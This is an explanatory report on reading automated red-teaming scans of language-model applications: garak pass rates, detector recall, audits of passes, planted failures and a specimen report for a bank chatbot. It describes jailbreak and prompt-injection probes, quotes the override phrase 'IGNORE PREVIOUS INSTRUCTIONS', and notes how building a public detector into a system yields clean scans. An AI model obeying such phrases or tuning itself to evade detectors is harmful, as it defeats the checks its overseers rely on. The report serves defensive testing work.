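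Tutorials show how small a first scan can be. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a Red Hat tutorial from September, uses the example of a company that has just released an internal chatbot, whose security team asks whether anyone has tested if it can be jailbroken. The tutorial then shows how to run a prompt injection probe. This is a reasonable way to learn the tool, but if the probe found nothing, a team that stopped there could truthfully tell its security department that it had tested the chatbot and found nothing, after using only a tiny part of garak.

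Other documents make scans part of a formal approval. NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* recommends scanning a model with garak, comparing the results with the company's own thresholds, retraining the model to close the gaps and then deploying it behind filters. An NVIDIA blog post about the same process says that a model that meets all the thresholds "can be considered trusted for deployment", but it recommends filters because some risk always remains. It doesn't say how a company should choose the thresholds, which largely determine what "trusted" means. Red Hat's *Building trust through AI red teaming* also combines tests before deployment with filters and continuous monitoring.

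A company can also rely on a scan that someone else ran. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) introduces a website that grades models from A to F, based on more than 1,000 reliability prompts, more than 200 adversarial prompts and a review of each model's documentation. Sima presents the grades as a way to give leadership and customers confidence in model approvals. If 200 adversarial prompts produced no hits, the upper 95% confidence bound on the model's hit rate would be about 1.5%, and that bound would apply only to similar prompts.

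### How people can misread the results

**A pass rate as a probability of safety**

NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports garak scans of a sample chatbot, the ABC bot, with increasing amounts of protection. It calls the pass rate a "protection rate". With every protection on, the bot scores 100% in nine of twelve categories, but in one category the model also scores 100% with no protection. Derczynski did not want garak to produce this kind of protection rate. The rate is the share of replies that the detectors passed, and it does not show that the bot blocks all attacks in those categories.

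**Comparisons across probes or versions.** The same table gives the bare model 92.8% on continuation prompts, which try to get a model to finish offensive text, and 27.3% on DAN prompts. These figures don't show that DAN is the greater danger, because they come from different prompts and detectors, and garak's DAN detectors may have counted harmless role-play as a hit.

Figures for the same category can also change meaning between versions. In March 2026, a garak developer proposed new results for the page in *docs* (jmartin-tech, 2026), using garak 0.14.0 and a newer model. By then, garak had switched from summarising a family of probes by its mean pass rate to using the lower quartile, the value that about a quarter of the probes fall at or below. If five probes have pass rates of 100%, 100%, 100%, 60% and 20%, the mean is 76% and the lower quartile is 60%. The reported score would therefore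 drop by 16 points between the old and new tables even if the target's behaviour had not changed.

The lower quartile can also hide a failure. If four probes pass every time and the fifth fails every time, the mean is 80% but the lower quartile is 100%. garak combines its grades by taking the minimum to avoid hiding failures like this, but someone who copies only the percentages into a report loses that safeguard.

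**A relative score can be mistaken for an absolute one.** NVIDIA's blog post reports that retraining improved a model's "product security" from 56% to 63%. These percentages are the shares of garak's probes on which the model did better than average, not the shares of attacks it resisted. A model could beat the average on every probe and still fail to resist most attacks, if the other models were worse. It could also resist every attack and score badly if the other models did the same, because a perfect result would then be only average.

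AILuminate's grades are mostly relative too. A system gets "Good" if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating replies as a reference based on two of the best small open models. If the reference fails on 4% of prompts, "Good" covers failure rates from 2% to 6%. MLCommons describes this grade on its results page as a competitive level of safety, which fits the calculation, but *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes it as the "minimum acceptable level of safety", given the current state of the art. A comparison with other models can't show whether a 6% failure rate is acceptable, because that depends on what the system is for.

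NVIDIA's scans of the ABC bot help show whether a bare model's result applies to an application built on it, because the underlying model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, stayed the same while the application around it changed. The table gives pass rates for four of the twelve categories.

| Category | Bare model | With safety instructions | Plus limits on topics | Plus checks on inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
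| Continuation | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| Malware generation | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Known bad signatures | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |

The bare model's results would have greatly understated protection in some categories and overstated it for continuation in the version with only instructions added. Adding a layer doesn't always increase measured protection, either, since the DAN figure fell when NVIDIA added the last one. That drop may be a scoring error, because a detector that searches for refusals could have failed to recognise the new layer's wording.

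The model in this table is old, and newer results are less encouraging. An automated review of the proposed update lists figures for Llama 3.3 70B, for which adding instructions lowered the pass rate on one family of probes from 45% to 13%. With all protections on, the bot passed only 11% of the time against TAP jailbreaks. NVIDIA's published page still has the old results.

**Errors counted as refusals.** Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a preview feature built on garak. The feature generates prompts about topics such as fraud and self-harm. If the model refuses a prompt, the feature tries stronger attacks, including translating the prompt into Chinese and using an attacker model that adapts. If any attack on a prompt works, the prompt counts as a success for the attacker. This is stricter than garak's usual success rate, which averages over replies.

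If the target returns an HTTP error, Red Hat's feature marks the prompt as refused without sending anything to the detector. Red Hat may have chosen this rule because some filters block a prompt by returning an error. But a target that is offline for the whole run would also appear to refuse every attack, with an attack success rate of zero. garak's newer breakdown by type of harm instead leaves the score empty when there is nothing to score.

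Red Hat's feature also has a category for replies that redirect the user or give a partial answer. It counts prompts with these replies as neither successful attacks nor safe. The attack success rate can therefore be zero even when the model gave many partial answers, so users should also check that the number of safe prompts matches the total.

These documents show that the misreadings are easy to make, but not how often people make them or that anyone released a dangerous system as a result.

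### What the rules and guidance ask for

No major set of rules treats a clean scan as sufficient. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. For high-risk uses such as hiring, it requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's purpose. The Act doesn't name a scanner or a passing score. A garak run could contribute to this testing, but a developer who accepts a hit rate of up to 5% would need a reason why that rate suits the system.

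Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also agree to report on their evaluations to the regulator and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples could easily expose a test in which every reply was an error message, but they are much less likely to reveal occasional failures wrongly scored as passes. If 1% of the passes were wrong, five samples would include one only about 5% of the time.

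NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk recommends that organisations test systems in conditions similar to their intended use, and record the risks they don't or can't measure. For a scan, that record would include the probes that didn't run and the detectors with unknown recall. OWASP's guide to red-teaming covers the model, the application built around it, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use, while a scan of a bare model covers only the model.

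In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted another NIST process to examine how benchmarks can mislead decision-makers. They studied 26 benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark could give users faulty information. All 26 had a significant risk of at least one kind, such as poor coverage or results that are hard for users to understand.

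The researchers gave each problem a severity from 0 to 1 and assumed that it would occur unless the benchmark's developers had taken steps against it. They rated unlimited benchmark runs at 0.8, because model developers can keep adjusting a model until it passes. AILuminate restricts repeated runs, which the researchers estimated would cut the likelihood of this problem by 70%, leaving a risk of 0.24. An open-source scanner has no such restriction, so its risk under this scheme would be 0.8.

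They gave a severity of 0.9 to another problem, in which a developer builds the benchmark's own detector into the system under test. If an application blocks every reply that a classifier flags, and the scanner uses the same classifier with the same settings, the scan will be clean however many failures the classifier misses. Keeping the detector secret, as MLCommons does, makes this harder to do. garak's detectors are public, so a user has to ask which filters the application uses.

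The severity scores are expert estimates. When five of the researchers scored one benchmark separately, their agreement was only moderate (0.53, where 1 is perfect), so the list of problems is more useful than the exact scores.

### What security teams report

The main survey on how professionals view automated testing comes from Cobalt, which has an interest in the result because it describes itself as a leader in "human-led, AI-powered" security services. Cobalt surveyed 455 security leaders and practitioners for its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), and 78% of teams reported false negatives from automated tools. Salivio (2026), in *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws*, adds that these false negatives were critical, that the respondents worked at organisations with more than 500 employees, and that a few were Cobalt customers.

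The 78% is the share of teams that had experienced at least one miss, not a miss rate. Most teams that use a tool for long enough will experience one. If each scan had a 7% chance of missing something critical that later came to light, a team that had run 20 scans would have a 77% chance of having seen at least one such miss. The 78% also covers automated tools in general, not just LLM scanners. And a team can report a miss only if it found the flaw some other way, so some of the other 22% may not have looked.

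Support for fully automated penetration testing fell from 29% in a similar 2025 survey to 9% in 2026. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) presents this as a loss of trust, but people can trust a scanner for routine checks and still want a person to do the rest. In both news reports, 47% of respondents also preferred a mix of automated and human testing, and 47% favoured automation for low-risk environments. Because these figures match, they may come from a single answer about using automation where the risk is low and people elsewhere.

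Answers also differed by role. In Cobalt's report, 57% of security leaders believed that their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, compared with 15% of the practitioners who do the work. If leaders are similarly optimistic about testing, the people who approve a release may trust a clean scan more than the people who ran it do. Cobalt's published figures can't confirm this because they don't separate leaders' answers about false negatives from practitioners' answers.

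### The case for scans as release gates

Automated scans are well suited to checking whether a change has brought back a known failure. 8kSec, a security training company, recommends using the scan as a gate, an automatic check that stops a release if the scan produces new findings. The scan then runs on every change. Scanning can also be cheap. The garak scan in *When Scanners Lie* covered 25 categories for less than $15.

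A detector can be good enough for a gate that checks whether an update has brought back old failures, even if it is too unreliable to show that failures are rare. Suppose an old jailbreak returns and works on 30% of replies, and the detector has a recall of 0.63. With one prompt and five independent replies, the chance of detecting the jailbreak at least once is 65%. With ten similar prompts and 50 independent replies in total, it is over 99.9%. The gate would be much less useful against a failure that returned in only one reply in 10,000.

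A change that looks harmless still needs a test, as the ABC bot shows. When NVIDIA added safety instructions to the bare model, the pass rate rose in eight of the twelve categories but fell from 92.8% to 69.5% for continuation prompts. A gate based on the average would have allowed the release, but one with a separate limit for each category could have stopped it until somebody found the cause.

A gate's limit on hits has to allow for false alarms, which can otherwise make the gate unusable. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, a probe that collects 1,280 of them will produce about six false hits, and a rule of no hits would block almost every release. Raising the limit to 1% would prevent this but let up to 12 hits through, and someone should still read them because any of them could be real. 8kSec's rule of stopping only for new findings avoids most repeated alarms, but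 it accepts every failure the previous release already had.

Teams can make a gate more relevant by adding their own tests. When a person discovers a jailbreak, the team can turn it into a garak probe and run it on every later release. Red Hat's feature lets a company define its own types of harm. Its example for a fictional bank includes questions about executives' pay and requests for investment advice, which no general-purpose set of probes would treat as off limits.

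The full logs are also worth keeping because a team that later gets a better detector can rescore the replies from earlier releases and check whether the gate missed any failures.

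## Local checks: measuring a scanner's misses on the system to be deployed

A team can also use saved logs to measure how many failures its own scanner missed. Published error rates are a poor substitute because a detector's accuracy varies with the type of attack and with the model that produced the replies. *When Scanners Lie* showed the variation by attack type for garak.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested how well Mistral Large marked two other models' answers to biology exam questions. Fiedler used Youden's J (recall plus specificity minus one), where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, which may be no better than guessing. Marking exam answers is a different task from spotting jailbreaks, but a team that used the Qwen figure for a Gemma application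 would have greatly overrated its detector.

### Reading a sample of the passes

Suppose a run records 2,000 passes and no hits, and people read 200 of the passes, chosen at random. If four are failures, the estimated false omission rate is 2%. The 95% interval is about 0.5% to 5%, so the run probably contains between 10 and 100 missed failures. If the readers find no failures, the 95% upper limit is still 1.5% by the rule of three, or about 30 missed failures.

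An audit like this can also show that a published recall figure is wrong for the target. A detector that caught 90% of failures would flag about 360 if it missed 40, and about 90 even if it missed only 10. A run with no hits and four failures in the sample therefore rules out 90% recall.

Reading the replies by hand takes a modest amount of labour. According to *JailbreakEval* (2024), one research group paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. At that rate and a minute per reply, two people reading 200 replies each would take under seven hours in total and cost about $183. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) reports paying crowd workers $0.96 per task, with nine workers for each reply. If each worker received that amount per reply, 200 replies would cost $1,728 with nine readers or $384 with two. Replies about chemistry or malware may need specialists, who charge more.

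Researchers sometimes skip this step. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only hits, on the grounds that labelling passes was "prohibitively inefficient". That made sense for a study of detector errors, since some of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of those attempts failed. But a team with a clean result has no hits to label, and it can use 200 confirmed refusals as evidence.

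### Choosing the passes and the readers

A random sample of the whole run consists mostly of replies to the largest probes. If a probe contributed 30 of the 2,000 passes, a sample of 200 would include only about three of them, even if that probe's detector never worked. Sampling by probe is safer, for instance reading ten passes from each of 20 probes. Ten passes can't show that failures are rare, because ten good replies are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. But they will usually expose a broken detector. If half of a probe's passes were failures, all ten would look fine only 0.1% of the time.

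The ten passes should come from different prompts, since replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. When probes differ in size, the team must multiply each probe's failure rate by its number of passes before adding the results. A second detector can flag extra passes to read, but those don't belong in the random sample.

Two people should label every reply, because readers disagree. For *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts labelled 100 jailbreak conversations and gave identical labels to 91. At that rate, readers would disagree on 18 of 200 replies, more than the four failures in the example. An audit would probably produce fewer disagreements, because most passes are plain refusals, but a single changed label would still move the estimate by a quarter. A third person can settle disagreements, and the team should report how many there were.

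The readers also need written rules and some practice. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outside labellers had to pass a quiz of ten examples before they started. The researchers rechecked 90 of the labels and agreed with 95% of them.

### An audit of 120 unflagged files

A recent census of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which give language models access to outside tools, is a useful template for such an audit. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned source code from 14,353 servers in the public registry, then hand-labelled 294 of the scanner's findings and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Two of the 120 files had a real problem, a miss rate of 1.7% (95% interval 0.5% to 5.9%).

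Kraishan sampled 42 findings from each of seven types of flaw and shuffled them so that labelling standards would not drift within a type. Sampling each type separately was useful because the share of findings that were real ranged from 17% for command injection to 93% for dependencies without a fixed version. Kraishan also wrote rules for each type and counted undecidable findings as false alarms. This is cautious when estimating precision, but in an audit of passes the cautious choice is to count doubtful replies as failures. Kraishan acknowledges the main weakness, which is that one person did all the labelling, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed.

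The scanner found nothing in at least 244,000 files. If the 120 files were a fair sample of those, a miss rate of 1.7% means that about 4,000 files had problems it missed, with an interval from about 1,100 to 14,000. The scanner made 4,719 findings in total, many of them false alarms, so it may have missed more real problems than it found.

Kraishan reports a recall of 94% to 100% within the labelled sample but notes that recall for the whole population is unknown. For one type of flaw, in which a server passes on a user's login token, 33 of the 42 flagged findings were real, and a check of 120 unflagged files found two more real problems. Dividing 33 by 35 gives 94%. But the 42 findings came from only 98 flagged servers, while the 120 files were about one in 2,000 of the unflagged ones, so each miss in the sample represents far more cases than each find does. A team that labels different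 proportions of the flagged and unflagged results has to scale both up to the full run before it calculates recall.

### Planting known failures

An audit of a clean run finds few failures or none, so it provides little evidence of what share of failures the detector would catch. To measure that share, a team has to supply some failures itself.

The quickest way to measure a detector's misses is to add replies that people have already labelled as failures to a saved log and rerun the detector. If it flags 45 of 50, its recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 96%. PyRIT's *Scorer Evaluations* explains how to do this with a file of replies and human scores, from which the tool calculates accuracy, precision and recall. Collecting the labelled replies takes the most work. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how Microsoft's PyRIT team spent months with red-teamers and outside experts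 to produce several hundred labelled examples. Other teams can use that set, though its replies come from other targets.

Rescoring a log tests only the detector. To test the prompts as well, a team can weaken a copy of its application and run the whole scan on it. For example, the team could add a fictitious customer record and instruct the copy to reveal that record to anyone who claims to be a bank employee. If the scan is clean, either its prompts never triggered the weakness or its detector missed the result.

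Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSecurer*, ran a large test of this kind on scanners for agent skills like those on ClawHub. They had a language model plant nine types of vulnerability in each of 20 skills, making 180 cases, and recorded exactly what it added. They took another 165 cases from an existing benchmark, Skill-Inject, and ran scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent on all 345.

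The table shows separately whether a scanner raised any alert, which means its report was not clean, and whether it identified the planted flaw, which requires an alert about that flaw. The ranges reflect alerts too vague to classify with confidence.

| Scanner | Any alert, 180 new cases | Flaw identified, 180 new cases | Any alert, 165 Skill-Inject cases | Flaw identified, 165 Skill-Inject cases |
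|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, rules only | 40.6% | 25.0–26.1% | 80.0% | 29.7–31.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.6% | 93.9% | 100% | 78.8–79.4% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector with Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard with Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 53.9–93.9% | 95.8% | 47.3–85.5% |

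When run without a language model, Cisco's scanner missed 164 of the 165 Skill-Inject cases. The one it caught contained the phrase "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". A clean result from that set-up would provide almost no evidence that such attacks were absent.

SkillSpector's rules raised an alert on 80% of the Skill-Inject cases but identified the planted flaw in only about 30%. In the remaining cases with alerts, about half of the total, a developer could deal with every alert, scan again and get a clean result with the planted flaw still there. Counting alerts alone would therefore have greatly overstated how often the scanner found the planted flaw.

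The choice of language model also affected recall. SkillSpector identified 99% of the flaws in the 180 new cases with Claude Sonnet 5, but 75% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A recall figure therefore applies only to the scanner and model tested together. With Sonnet, the three scanners cost between 5 and 17 cents per skill.

Mecca and colleagues' own scanner identified all 345 flaws, but the test may have favoured it. They had chosen its language model because it did best on 165 of these flaws, and they planted the other 180 in skills where the scanner had previously found nothing.

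For the three existing scanners, another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified each alert as about the planted flaw or not. The researchers checked 64 of the cases by hand, and their labels matched the model's in 52 (81%). The model's labels were reliable for the other two scanners (46 of 48 matched) but poor for AI-Infra-Guard (6 of 16). The hand-checked sample favoured uncertain cases, so agreement across the full set was probably higher. A team that plants 50 failures can avoid this problem by checking every match itself.

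### Why a planted failure may be easier to find

A good score on planted failures is weaker evidence than a bad one. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. According to their counts for 16 test programs, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 known bugs that developers had introduced by accident. One likely reason is that the planted bugs were close to code that runs on almost any input, while the accidental ones were in places that inputs seldom reach.

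A failure planted in a language model can be too easy to find in the same way. A simple probe will catch an application set up to reveal a secret to anyone who asks, but a real application may reveal one only late in a long conversation, after a particular document has been loaded.

Planted flaws can also look out of place. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns that they may come with sudden changes in style, which a language model could learn to spot instead of the flaw. Training a weakness into a model leaves traces as well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) detected such training from the internal activity of 33 models, each trained to show one particular behaviour. The paper calls the signals artificially strong and recommends mixing in unrelated training data. An LLM scanner reads only a model's replies, so this is indirect evidence that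 it would find trained-in weaknesses too easily.

Using real failures from past incidents or manual red-teaming avoids some of these problems. It also helps if the person who plants the failures doesn't know which probes the scan will use.

### Confirming that the scan reached the target

The scan should take the same route as a user's message, with the same model version, instructions, filters and tools. The ABC bot's pass rates changed each time NVIDIA added a layer, so scanning the bare model is not a substitute for scanning the deployed system.

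Next, the team should compare the number of prompts sent with the number of replies scored. garak marks each attempt in its log as 0 if it was never sent, 1 if the target replied but no detector scored the reply, and 2 if scoring finished. The team should also count empty replies separately. Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, warns in *empty output* that empty replies can lead to misclassification, and lists token limits as one possible cause of them. Some attacks are very long, so a token limit could remove those from the test.

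A target can get a perfect score without answering. garak's *Basic test*, which checks that the software is installed properly, sends blank prompts to a dummy target that always returns blank replies. A detector that passes everything gives the target 10 out of 10. This is the right result for a self-test, but a misconfigured scan of a real application could also produce a perfect score.

Detectors can also fail to return a result. Mecca and colleagues had to drop Claude Fable 5 as a detector because its cybersecurity safeguards stopped every run. When AI-Infra-Guard used DeepSeek, 37 of its 180 scans of the new cases failed, and the researchers counted those failures as missed flaws. Kraishan excluded servers without available code from the totals and reported how many there were. Either approach is sound, as long as nobody counts a missing result as a pass.

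Finally, the scan should include a probe that is known to succeed. The team could ask the application to repeat a harmless made-up word and set a detector to flag that word. If the run records no hit, something between the prompt and the report is broken. Running the probe at the start and end also catches a login that expired partway through. The probe doesn't measure recall, because a made-up word is much easier to detect than a real failure.

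### A specimen report

The following report describes a clean scan of a fictional bank's chatbot.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Customer-service chatbot, release 4.2, scanned on 1 December 2026 |
| Configuration | Live model, instructions, filters and account tools, reached through the customer website with a test account |
| Scanner | garak 0.18.0, with the settings file and full log attached |
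| Probes | 20 probes (list attached), 420 prompts, five replies per prompt |
| Attempts | 2,100 sent and 2,000 scored; 76 timed out and 24 replies were empty |
| Result | No hits in 2,000 scored replies |
| Known-success probe | Ten hits in ten attempts, five before the scan and five after it |
| Detector recall | 45 of 50 planted failures (90%, 95% interval 79% to 96%); lowest for leaks of account data, at 7 of 10 |
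| Audit of passes | Two people read 200 passes, ten per probe, and found no failures; they disagreed on three, which a third person judged harmless; upper 95% bound 1.5%, or about 30 replies |
| Exclusions | Languages other than English, images, attackers who adapt, the payments tool, access to other customers' accounts |
| Finding | The scan and the audit found no failures. This does not show that the chatbot is secure, and the scan did not test the excluded items. |

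The recall entry follows Gao's recommendation to publish attack success rates with the detector's precision and recall on replies that people have labelled. For an LLM detector, the attached settings should include the model, its instructions, the scoring scale and the temperature. Song explains that PyRIT turns such settings into a short code and stores the detector's measured accuracy under it, so a user can check whether a figure belongs to the exact detector in use.

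Two studies are good models for wording the finding. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each of several leading models and found none that worked broadly on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote that this "does not guarantee security" but indicates more robustness against the common attacks they tested. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of any of the 14,353 servers. Kraishan gives an upper bound of 0.03% for such cases and limits the conclusion to overt instructions, because the scanner's patterns can't recognise disguised ones.

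The specimen's upper bound of 1.5% on missed failures comes from the audit and depends only on a fair sample and careful readers. Applying the rule of three to the specimen's other figures (no hits in 2,000 replies and a recall of 90%) gives a much lower bound of 0.17%. But that calculation assumes that the detector catches real failures as often as planted ones, and that five replies to one prompt are as informative as one reply to each of five prompts.
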